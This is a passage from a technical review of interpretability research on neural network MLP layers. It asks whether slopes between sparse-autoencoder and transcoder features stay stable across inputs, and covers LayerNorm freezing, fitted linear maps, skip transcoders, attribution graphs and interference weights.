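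The predictions were very accurate on the prompt `{'name': '`, where the dictionary feature is strongly active. They failed on `{'name': testing testing`, where the feature is inactive, and the actual changes were smaller. The researchers seem to have used the same predicted coefficients for both prompts. If so, the failure means that the slopes from one input don't apply to the other. The functions could still be perfectly straight on the second prompt, with different slopes.

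In one case, a slope changed sign between two tokens. According to the gradient, the token "VERY" should have strongly activated the dictionary feature. The researchers gradually moved the input embedding from the apostrophe to "VERY", changing only the input to the second MLP. The feature's activation rose, then levelled off and fell. They suggest that a point halfway between two token embeddings may not mean much, because the model never receives such an input.

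### The normalization step

In these models, a normalization step called LayerNorm rescales the vector before it reaches the MLP. Leaving out some details, it divides the vector $v$ by its length. One can differentiate this step along with the MLP, or freeze it by treating the length as a constant. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the normalized vector and $\hat v=v/|v|$, the two choices give

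$$\text{frozen: }\;\frac{g}{|v|},\qquad \text{differentiated: }\;\frac{g-(g\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v}{|v|}.$$

Making $v$ longer doesn't change the normalized vector, so the slope along $v$ is zero. Differentiating the normalization therefore removes the part of the gradient that points along $v$. Nanda suggested that this part could be large. In a small model, the current token's representation makes up much of $v$, and the gradient of a feature that detects this token points largely in the same direction.

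This can make two gradients look different even if the MLP behaves identically. Suppose $g$ is the same on two inputs, but its cosine with $v$ is 0.8 on the first and 0 on the second. The cosine between the two frozen gradients is 1, but between the differentiated gradients it is only 0.6, because the first has lost its component along $v$ and the second never had one.

The same effect probably explains why the choice matters much more for "testing" than for "dont". The vectors for "dont" and "doesn't" are presumably similar, so differentiation removes much the same part from both gradients. The vector for "testing" is less similar to the one for "doesn't", and the cosine falls from 0.77 to 0.32.

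The frozen figures apply to feature-to-feature functions through the MLP alone. Farnik and colleagues' upstream SAE takes as input the vector that goes straight into $W_1$, so the normalization happens before their upstream features and isn't part of the function. For features in the shared channel before the normalization, the differentiated gradient is the exact local slope.

The researchers don't say whether they froze the normalization when they compared the 48 inputs for the dictionary feature. If they differentiated through it, some of the difference between 0.70 and 0.11 may come from the normalization rather than the MLP.

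### Stable slopes can still be wrong

The researchers recommend freezing the normalization where possible, but their ablations don't consistently support this. For each of five features, they used the gradient to estimate how much the token embedding and the attention output contributed to the feature's score. They compared these estimates with the effect of setting each component to zero, on the 200 inputs that activated the feature most and on another 200 spread evenly over its range of activations.

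| Feature | Which estimates were better |
|---|---|
| An opening bracket and quotation mark in code | Little difference |
| "it is" after punctuation | Differentiated; the frozen ones failed completely |
| "'t" | Differentiated |
| "is" in texts about religion or politics | Frozen, on the evenly spread inputs |
| Apostrophe in a Python dictionary | Frozen, slightly, on the top 200 |

For the "'t" feature, freezing made the gradients much more similar across inputs but the estimates less accurate. One likely reason is that setting a large component to zero shortens $v$, so the normalization scales up everything that remains, and the frozen gradient leaves out this rescaling. A slope can therefore be nearly constant across inputs and still be wrong for a particular intervention.

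Estimates were generally more accurate on the 200 top inputs than on the evenly spread ones. For the dictionary feature, accuracy fell sharply on the evenly spread inputs, even though all of them activated the feature.

The "'t" feature also provides the study's clearest example of a misleading estimate. On one input, the gradient estimate of attention's total contribution was only 0.34, excluding attention's bias and its contribution from the marker that opens the text, which suggested that attention hardly mattered. But replacing the attention output with the output from a prompt where the feature was off changed the feature's activation by 1.12.

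They suggest that the replacement captured nonlinear effects in the MLP that the gradient missed. That may be right, but the two numbers could differ even if the MLP were linear, because the replacement changed the entire attention output, including the parts that the 0.34 leaves out, and brought in whatever the other prompt's output contributes. The example is a good reason not to dismiss a component because its slope-based score is small, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate the slope was.

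### Why strongly activating inputs agree

The researchers hypothesize that the inputs that strongly activate a feature lie close together in activation space, in a region where the MLP behaves in much the same way. In the formula for $g_i$, the neurons that matter for the feature would then be at similar points on their curves for these inputs.

High scores alone might produce this agreement between inputs. Suppose ten neurons raise the feature's score and ten lower it. Each neuron is either on or off, and each one that is on adds a vector to the gradient. These vectors are perpendicular to each other and equal in length. On a high-scoring input, nine raising neurons and one lowering neuron are on. On a low-scoring input, one raising neuron and five lowering neurons are on. Which neurons of each type are on is random.

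| Inputs compared | Dictionary feature | Random example |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring with each other | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Low-scoring with each other | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| High-scoring with low-scoring | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The example gives the same ordering as the real feature, with no clusters of similar inputs. High-scoring inputs have similar slopes because there are few ways to get a high score.

The two explanations imply different results for weaker activations. In the random example, agreement would decline gradually as the score fell. If activating inputs form a separate region, agreement could drop suddenly at the region's edge. Agreement does change suddenly near the point where the dictionary feature starts to fire, which favours the researchers' hypothesis, although the evidence comes from one feature and 48 inputs.

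### Averaging over activating inputs

If a feature's gradients are similar across the inputs that strongly activate it, their average can describe the feature with one vector instead of a new one for every text. This average has been proposed as a more robust description. If many gradients have the same length and a mean pairwise cosine of $c$, their average has a typical cosine of about $\sqrt c$ with each of them. For the 24 high-scoring inputs this is about 0.84, noticeably higher than the 0.70 from using the gradient of another high-scoring input. For the 24 low-scoring inputs, it is about 0.56.

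The researchers averaged the gradient over the 100 inputs that most strongly activated the dictionary feature. They used this average to rank all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary by how much each token's embedding should raise the feature's score, then made a second ranking with the gradient from a single input. The two top-200 lists had 119 tokens in common, whereas two random lists would share about one. The apostrophe, which should be near the top, ranked 159th with the single gradient and 87th with the average. But the highest-ranked tokens still made no sense, so averaging had not fixed whatever was wrong with the single gradient.

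An average slope can also be wrong for every input. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(A+5B-4)$ from earlier has a slope of 1 with respect to $A$ when $B$ is present and 0 when it is absent. If $B$ is present on half the inputs, the average slope is 0.5, which matches neither. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) write more generally in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements".

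They study the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that averages Jacobians over many texts to find out which words an activation inclines a model to produce. To measure how consistently the model responds to a direction $v$ in different contexts, they define its context coherence,

$$\rho_c(v)=\frac{\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_c[G_c v]\,\big\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\|G_c v\|\big]},$$

where $G_c$ is the Jacobian in context $c$, averaged over later token positions. It is 1 if the response always points the same way and close to 0 if the responses cancel. The figure of 0.84 above is the same kind of ratio, calculated for gradients instead of responses. Reporting it alongside an average slope would show whether the average hides a disagreement.

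There is one situation in which an average slope has a precise meaning. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a classical identity to show that, if the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear fit. With one input variable, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f(x),x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} .$$

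For other distributions, the average slope can differ from the slope of the best linear fit. If $f$ is a ReLU and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the average slope is 0.75 and the best linear fit has a slope of 0.84. Yan and colleagues derive a formula for this difference. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in transformers are far from normal, with a few extremely large values. Keeping only the inputs that activate one feature probably makes the distribution even less normal.

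Averaging over selected inputs seems to work better than averaging over all of them. Yan and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens identified intermediate concepts significantly better when they kept only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians. Because they selected by Jacobian size rather than by a feature's activation, this supports selecting inputs but not the particular selection method that the 2024 study proposed.

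### Larger models and gated MLPs

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these comparisons for a single MLP layer in a larger language model, or for a gated MLP of any size. Most current models have gated MLPs, whose slopes may well vary more because the mixed derivative between two features can be large even where the gate's activation function is locally linear.

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the Jacobians of gated MLPs at individual tokens and compare each one with a transcoder's Jacobian at the same token. Comparing the MLP's Jacobians at different tokens would take little extra work and could help show how much the slope changes from one input to another.

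Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated 1,000 Jacobians for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, one for each text sample. Much of their analysis concerns the average of these matrices. Each matrix covers a whole block, including attention and the skip connection. The skip connection adds the same identity matrix on every input, so comparing the Jacobians directly would make the slopes look too stable. Across the layers of Llama, the norm of the Jacobian without this identity matrix falls from 96% to 52% of the norm of the full Jacobian.

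Ostrow and colleagues measured context coherence in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The directions that the Jacobian lens ranks highest were more coherent than random ones in all four, and coherence fell steadily down the ranking. So in these models too, some directions have much more consistent effects than others. But the Jacobians in this study span many attention and MLP layers, from the middle of the model to its final layer.

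The most discouraging evidence comes from removing features completely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of SAE trained on the shared channel after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed each feature on up to 64 inputs where it was active and recorded how the model's scores for all next tokens changed. Removing a feature always shifts the channel along the same decoder direction, so any difference between inputs in the direction of the effect comes from the later layers and the final normalization.

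Among 10,632 features that were selected for their role in recalling a city's country and had enough data, only 25 changed the scores in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied but stayed mostly within a few dimensions. Such structure was much rarer among 239 features involved in tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, where only three had effects that stayed within a few dimensions and another three had a consistent direction.

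Hoang and colleagues point out that the task requires some of this variation. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. These counts could also greatly understate how stable the slopes through any one MLP are, because the measured effects pass through all the remaining layers and removing a feature is a larger change than a slope describes.

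## Whether one fixed linear map can serve for all inputs

If the slope between two features hardly changed from one text to another, a single matrix could replace all the separate Jacobians. It would predict the downstream activations from the upstream ones on any input:

$$s^{\text{down}}\approx W s^{\text{up}}+c .$$

A fixed linear map $W$ can be exact only if every feature-to-feature function is a straight line with the same slope in every context. The usual test is to record activations on many texts, fit $W$ to them and measure how well it predicts the output features. But $W$ can predict well even when its entries are very different from the real slopes.

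### Good predictions from wrong slopes

Suppose a downstream feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(A-1)$, where the upstream feature $A$ is always 0, 1 or 2. Another upstream feature, $B$, has no effect on it. In real text, though, $B$ is 1 whenever $A$ is 2, and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit then gives $B$ a weight of 1 and $A$ a weight of 0. It predicts the downstream feature perfectly on every text, but fails as soon as someone changes one feature by itself. On an input where $A$ is 2 and $B$ is 1:

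| Change | Fitted matrix predicts | Jacobian predicts | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $A$ | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Remove $B$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The Jacobian overestimates the effect of removing $A$ because of the bend at 1, but it identifies the right feature. A fitted weight depends on which activations occur together in the data, whereas a Jacobian entry measures the effect of changing one feature by itself.

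For normally distributed inputs, where the fitted matrix equals the average Jacobian, Belrose and Rigg derive the best linear fit to an MLP from its weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs. For an ungated MLP, their derivation gives

$$W_{\text{fit}}=W_2\,\operatorname{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(z)]\big)\,W_1 ,$$

which is the Jacobian formula with each neuron's slope replaced by its average. But SAE features are far from normally distributed, since they are zero on most tokens and never negative. A matrix fitted to them can therefore be as misleading as the one in the example.

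### Linear maps between features in Pythia-70M

An early test of the idea comes from Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023) in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*. They took SAEs from before and after the MLPs of Pythia-70M and trained two kinds of map, a single matrix and a small MLP, to predict the downstream features from the upstream ones. They counted a downstream feature as linear if the matrix's error minus the small MLP's error was below 0.001, after normalizing for the size of the layer's activations.

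| Layer | Features counted as linear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

They then retrained the matrix on the linear features only, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. One downstream feature in layer 1 came out as

$$0.26\,(\text{“former”})+0.23\,(\text{“old”})+0.10\,(\text{“young”}),$$

where each term is an upstream feature that activates on that word. On one text the "former" feature has an activation of 9.4, so it contributes about 2.4. Riggs and colleagues read the formula as a weighted OR, since any one of the three words is enough to activate the downstream feature.

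They also describe their results as correlational. Other upstream features may be active whenever "former" appears, and the penalty tends to put all the weight on one of them. In another of their examples, a feature for "said" with no quotation before it has a weight of 0.68 on a feature for "said" and −0.21 on a feature for "said" after a quotation. The negative weight could mean that the MLP subtracts the second feature. But a fit could also produce it if the MLP detects quotations in some other way, because the downstream feature is weaker after quotations in either case.

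The features that a linear map described poorly were often outliers, with very high activations on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. Ten of the 20 worst features in layers 1 to 4 were such outliers. In layer 5, the matrix did far worse than the small MLP overall, even though 99.1% of the features passed. The worst feature's difference was 1.56, more than 100 times the next largest.

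### An easy threshold for rare features

Riggs and colleagues call the 0.001 threshold "sort of arbitrary", and rare features can pass it easily. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, with an activation of 3. A map that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of $9/10{,}000=0.0009$. Even if the small MLP were perfect, the two errors would differ by less than 0.001, so the feature would count as linear although the map never predicts that it is active.

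This assumes that the errors are averaged over all tokens, which *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* doesn't specify. A reader of the post asked about this, and also whether the errors came from tokens held out of training. Rare features are common in SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that most SAE features in *Gemma Scope 2*, their large collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, activate infrequently.

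The normalization may also favor later layers. The typical length of the MLP's output vector rises from about 4 in layer 1 to about 54 in layer 5. If a few outlier features supply most of that length, normalizing by it makes every other feature's error look smaller. This could explain some of the rise from 78% to 99.1%. A fairer test would measure either how much of each feature's own variance the matrix explains or the errors only on tokens where the feature is active.

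The matrix might also have done better with a different fitting method. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) trained a linear map to imitate GPT-2's second MLP. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, the map explained about 25% of the variance in the MLP's output, whereas the exact least-squares solution explained 95%. Riggs and colleagues also used gradient descent, but on SAE features instead of raw activations, so it is unclear whether their matrices also fell well short of the best linear fit.

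### The best linear fit to a whole MLP

Whipp calculated the exact fit for all 12 MLPs in each of three small models, using the MLP's raw input and output vectors:

| Model | Variance explained, worst MLP | Variance explained, best MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22% | 99.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 45% | 99% |
| llama-160m (gated) | 37% | 98% |

The linear fit explains 95% of the variance for GPT-2's second MLP but only 45% for Pythia-160m's, even though the two models have the same width, number of layers and activation function. A model's design is therefore not enough to predict how linear its layers will be. The pattern across layers was almost the same for Wikipedia, a novel and a book of puzzles, so the results barely depend on the text.

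Nearly all the variance in that MLP's output lies along one direction, which the matrix predicts well, so the 99.6% mostly reflects the fit in that direction. For the median entry of the output vector, the fit explains only 16% of the variance. A downstream feature that points in some other direction could have a poor linear fit.

Replacing an MLP with a linear map can badly hurt the model's predictions even when the map fits the MLP's output well. Whipp measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In llama-160m, the linear fit to the first MLP explains 96% of the variance, but using it in place of the MLP raises perplexity from about 41 to about 117.

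Whipp added 16 products of inputs to the matrix, and the median gain was less than one percentage point of explained variance. The remaining computation therefore isn't just a simple quadratic correction, although a quadratic with many more terms might capture more of it.

### Choosing between the matrix and the MLP

A matrix that fails on some tokens could still be good enough on the others. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and four Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh fitted a matrix to each MLP on 10,000 tokens, then measured how much the model's loss on each token rose when the matrix replaced the MLP. A simple classifier, called the gate, was trained to route each token to either the matrix or the MLP based on the MLP's input.

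In the GPT-2 models, the gate sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the matrix, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. The Pythia models, the source of most of the evidence on feature-to-feature functions, were harder to linearize. Using the matrix for every token raised perplexity by at most 3.7% in any layer of GPT-2 Large, but by 1.9% to 513% across the layers of Pythia-2.8B.

These results are for changing one layer at a time, and the harm accumulates when several are changed together. Replacing 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLPs raised perplexity by 246% before any retraining. A small perplexity increase from replacing one MLP also doesn't prove that the MLP is nearly linear, because the model might not need it much. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing perplexity when the matrix replaces the MLP with perplexity when the MLP is deleted.

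Balogh's later measurements did not support an initial hypothesis that the gate separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, then measured again, on other texts, how much worse each did with the matrix instead. The correlation between the old and new measurements was 0.04 on different Wikipedia articles and −0.06 on fiction. About a quarter of the listed tokens that appeared in those Wikipedia articles did better with the matrix. Thirteen properties of each token and its position, including word frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how much worse tokens did with the matrix.

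Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context. The same word can need the MLP in one sentence while the matrix is adequate in another, as one would expect if slopes vary between inputs. The evidence against a fixed list of words is strong, though some of the 221 tokens may have been on the list by chance. To be listed, a token needed only ten occurrences and an average cost above 0.05, so a single occurrence with a cost of 0.5 could be enough.

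The evidence that context predicts whether a token needs the MLP is weaker. Given one token that needs it and one that doesn't, the gate ranked them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In layer 12, a gate given only the token's embedding scored 56.8%, almost as high as the 57.5% for a gate given only the contribution of context.

### A few inputs with large errors

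The gate can be this inaccurate and still work because linearizing the MLP barely increases the loss on most tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003. But for one token in 20 it was at least 0.45, which makes the correct next token at least 36% less likely. These large increases can't be seen in an average over all tokens.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. It grouped tokens by how many of seven usually active neurons were on. Deleting the MLP raised perplexity by 10.1% for tokens with all seven on and by 43.3% for the roughly 2% of tokens with none on. The pattern didn't appear in the larger GPT-2 models.

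For a single pair of features, the problem can be much worse. Take the neuron $\text{ReLU}(A+5B-4)$ from earlier, with $A$ spread evenly between 0 and 3, and let $B$ be 1 on only one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. The neuron is off unless $B$ is present, and then its output is $A+1$. The best linear fit is approximately

$$0.001\,A+2.5\,B-0.0015 .$$

This fit explains 89% of the variance, and its mean squared error is 0.00075, low enough to pass a threshold of 0.001. But its weight for $A$ is 0.001, while the real slope is 1 whenever the neuron is on. If $A$ is 3 and $B$ is present, removing $A$ lowers the output by 3, but the fit predicts a drop of 0.003.

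The fit is correct for $A$ on the 999 inputs where $A$ is inactive, but someone drawing a circuit for $A$ would look at the one input where it is active.

### Adding a fixed map to a transcoder

A fixed matrix can still be useful if something else handles the inputs it gets wrong. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, combine the two in a skip transcoder, which adds a matrix from the MLP's input directly to its output:

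$$f(x)=W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2 .$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the transcoder's encoder and decoder, not the MLP's own weights. Training adjusts all the matrices together. Paulo and colleagues suggest that $W_{\text{skip}}$ reproduces the linear part of the MLP, so the sparse features can represent the rest. An ordinary transcoder is badly suited to that linear part, because with 32 active features its output can respond to changes along at most 32 independent directions of the input.

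They measured how much the loss of Pythia-160m rose when transcoders with 32,768 features replaced its MLPs:

| Active features | Without the fixed map | With the fixed map |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The map removed 41% of the increase with 32 active features and 60% with 64, although it adds only about 1% to the number of parameters. The 60% may be too high, because the ordinary transcoder oddly got worse when it could use more features. Automated scores for how well a language model could explain the features were about the same or slightly better with the map. McDougall and colleagues also found that the map improved reconstruction in Gemma 3.

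A skip transcoder splits each slope into a constant part and an input-dependent part. For upstream feature $j$ and downstream feature $i$, the constant part is $e_i\cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_j$, and the rest comes from the active transcoder features. These sparse features can also reproduce some of the MLP's linear behaviour, so the constant part may differ from the average slope. The constant part can connect every upstream feature to every downstream one, so it doesn't by itself make a circuit sparser.

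McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without the fixed map for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Comparing the constant part of each slope with how much the rest varies would show how much of a skip transcoder's behaviour one matrix can describe. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread replaces the MLP with many linear maps, only a few of which are active on any input.

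## How transcoders replace curvature with switches

A transcoder is a kind of MLP, so the chain rule gives its slopes in the same way, except that the middle factor is different. A GELU neuron's slope varies smoothly with its input, whereas a transcoder feature's slope is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. The slope through a transcoder therefore stays constant until one of its features switches on or off.

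### The slope through a transcoder

Let $v$ be a direction at the MLP's input, such as an upstream feature's decoder direction, and let $u$ be a direction at its output, such as a downstream feature's encoder row. Transcoder feature $k$ has an encoder vector $\text{enc}_k$ and a decoder vector $\text{dec}_k$. As with an MLP's neurons, each feature contributes a product of three numbers: $\text{enc}_k\cdot v$, the feature's own slope and $u\cdot\text{dec}_k$. Since the feature's own slope is 1 or 0, only the active features remain in the sum:

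$$J_{uv}(x)=\sum_{k\in A(x)}(u\cdot\text{dec}_k)(\text{enc}_k\cdot v),$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of transcoder features that are active on input $x$. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the Jacobian of any ReLU layer as a sum of this kind, and calls it a natural standard form for the layer's weights. One can double a unit's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing what the layer computes, and this leaves every term of the sum unchanged too.

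Training fixes all the terms, and the input only determines which of them count. (A skip transcoder adds one more term, which counts on every input.) Here is a small example with three features in a ReLU transcoder:

| Feature | $\text{enc}_k\cdot v$ | $u\cdot\text{dec}_k$ | Raw score now | Contribution to the slope when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
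| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Features 1 and 2 are on, so the slope is 0.2. As the input moves along $v$, the slope stays at 0.2 until a distance of 1.5, where feature 3 switches on and the slope jumps to 0.8. At a distance of 2.5, feature 2 switches off and the slope becomes 1.0. For a move of 1, the original slope gives the exact change, but for a move of 3 it gives 0.6 when the actual change is 1.6.

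Context changes the slope through the same switches. If another upstream feature raises feature 3's raw score from −0.9 to −0.1, feature 3 stays off and the slope is still 0.2. If it raises the score to 0.1, feature 3 turns on and the slope becomes 0.8. If two texts share no active transcoder features, their slopes have no terms in common.

With a ReLU, the output changes slope at a switch but stays continuous. With a JumpReLU, it also jumps by the feature's threshold times $u\cdot\text{dec}_k$. The output has no curvature between switches. This describes the transcoder, whose slopes may not match those of the MLP it replaces.

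### A fixed factor and a changing one

Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to connect features in different layers. Take feature $i$ in an early layer's transcoder and feature $i'$ in a later one, both at the same token. The later transcoder reads the shared channel, so its feature's raw score is a bias plus one contribution from each earlier component. Replacing the early MLP with its transcoder splits that MLP's contribution further, into one part per transcoder feature:

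$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } i' \;=\; z_i(x)\,\big(\text{dec}_i\cdot\text{enc}_{i'}\big).$$

The early feature's contribution to the later feature's raw score is its activation on this input multiplied by a product of weights that is the same on every input. If the product of weights is 0.3, the early feature contributes 1.2 when its activation is 4, and 0.3 when its activation is 1.

The nonlinearity has moved into $z_i(x)$, which depends on the input through the early feature's own threshold. The remaining connection between the two features is a linear addition to the shared channel.

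Dunefsky and colleagues prefer transcoders to gradients through the original MLP because those gradients have no fixed factor that describes the connection between two features in general. With a transcoder, one can rank every early feature by its fixed product with the later feature's encoder, including features that are inactive on the current text. In their Polish surnames example, this ranking could reveal an English surnames feature with the same effect.

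They came across almost exactly this case in GPT-2 small, while trying to work out what a layer 8 feature responds to without reading any of the texts that activate it. One of its inputs was a layer 6 feature that probably represented surnames in general, since the two layer 0 features with the largest fixed products with it were for Eastern European surnames ("kowski", "chenko") and English surnames ("Burnett", "Hawkins"). Other inputs were features for an opening bracket, years and semicolons. They guessed that the layer 8 feature activates on semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

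In the surnames example, the Polish feature might sometimes be active while the later feature is off. A positive product between them doesn't rule this out, because other features can make negative contributions and the total still has to exceed the threshold.

The second factor is also fixed only for the direct path through the shared channel. A path through an attention head has an extra factor, the weight with which one token attends to another, and that depends on the input. A path through the transcoder of a layer in between contributes

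$$z_i(x)\sum_{k\in A(x)}\big(\text{dec}_i\cdot\text{enc}_k\big)\big(\text{dec}_k\cdot\text{enc}_{i'}\big),$$

which is the early feature's activation times the slope formula from before, with $v=\text{dec}_i$ and $u=\text{enc}_{i'}$. So the switches come back as soon as a path crosses another MLP layer.

### Freezing everything else on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs on the same split. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They want every edge to be exactly linear on one prompt, so they must deal with three sources of nonlinearity.

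An attention head computes how much each token draws from each earlier token, then adds up linearly transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in those proportions. Only the proportions are nonlinear, so fixing them at their values on the prompt makes the head linear. Freezing the normalization makes that step linear too. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and each edge ends at the first feature it reaches, so it never passes through an activation function. The part of an MLP's output that the features fail to reconstruct becomes a constant in the graph.

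For transcoders that each replace a single MLP, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ as a product that amounts to

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;\text{enc}_t^{\top}\,J_{\text{frozen}}\,\text{dec}_s .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $J_{\text{frozen}}$ sums all the routes from source to target through skip connections and frozen attention heads. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target. If there is no attention or normalization between source and target, $J_{\text{frozen}}$ is the identity matrix and the edge is the product from Dunefsky and colleagues.

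The target's raw score on the prompt is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus a bias. Removing a source feature while holding all other nodes fixed therefore lowers the raw score by exactly $A_{s\to t}$, with no error from curvature even if the source was very active.

However, freezing the attention patterns leaves the computation behind them out of the graph. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns.

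The graphs also include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show this suppression because the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They suggest one could also look for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning removing a single other feature would switch them on.

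### How well the predicted effects held up

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing features in the original model, and they point out that part of this test is almost bound to succeed. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, then changing A with attention frozen changes B's raw score through the same weights that define the edge. The informative part is whether B then affects feature C as predicted, because that happens only if the original MLPs respond roughly as the transcoder features do.

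In one test, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the relative change in the activation of each feature downstream. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another according to the graph. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge, scale each feature's incoming edges to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix $M$. The sum over paths of every length is then

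$$M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I .$$

The Spearman correlation between influence and actual effect was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that both quantities put all the pairs in the same order, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be larger. But the correlation doesn't establish that a feature changes by the predicted amount, or even in the predicted direction, because it doesn't reflect the sizes of the effects and taking absolute values removes their signs.

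In a second test, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the frozen model that the graph describes, then compared the direction and size of the resulting changes in the models' internal vectors. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, this is the error we would expect from two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8, since $1+1-2\times0.8=0.4$. So the frozen model seems to get the size of the change about right after one layer, and most of the error is in its direction.

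The errors compound in later layers, and they affect the size of the predicted change much more than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible, since the original model rescales its vectors after a change and the frozen one doesn't. They held the attention patterns fixed in both models, so even the figures for one layer exclude any effect a feature has by changing those patterns.

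*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a related test on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], removing single transcoder features from the original model. It reports accuracy comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues, although the tests aren't identical.

To change the model's output, Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values rather than just remove them. For example, when the model completes an acronym as "DAG", reversing the activation of a feature for saying "A" as the second letter has only a minor effect, and a clear effect requires −5 times the original value. They think this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Other features may do the same job, and here they intervene on a single feature that affects the output through others. An edge can therefore be exact within the frozen model but belong to only a small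 part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Large weights that do nothing

If the product $\text{dec}_i\cdot\text{enc}_{i'}$ is the same on every input, it can be computed without running any prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the model's circuits from the largest products, but two features that never occur together can have a large product, which then has no effect on any real text. They call this problem interference.

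Such products are hard to avoid because the shared channel has far fewer dimensions than there are features. In 1,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of around 0.03. But among ten million random unit vectors, the one closest to a given vector has a dot product of about 0.16 with it.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduces the effect in a small network trained to recover 100 features after passing them through 20 dimensions. Each feature should connect only to itself, but the trained network also has many weights between different features. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the accidental weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in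 size, so discarding small weights wouldn't separate them. They say that avoiding this problem was the main reason for studying attribution graphs one prompt at a time.

In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes the model name a game. Many of its largest products were with features that had no clear connection to games. They then took 1,000 features and checked which pairs were ever active together across about 150 million tokens. Even among positive products beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share belonged to pairs that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together in rarer texts. The test also provides little evidence about negative products, since a strongly negative product might be the reason two features are never active together.

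Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a weight that makes predictions worse whenever it affects them. Their one-layer transformer can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because this weight connects two tokens, a badly chosen set of features can't explain it.

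Large weights can also cancel. One transcoder feature in the same model activates on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Attention supplies a second input from position that almost exactly offsets the first, so their sum is nearly constant. The weight from the line break token is small, but other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights, so the input from attention is enough to switch the feature on only at a line break.

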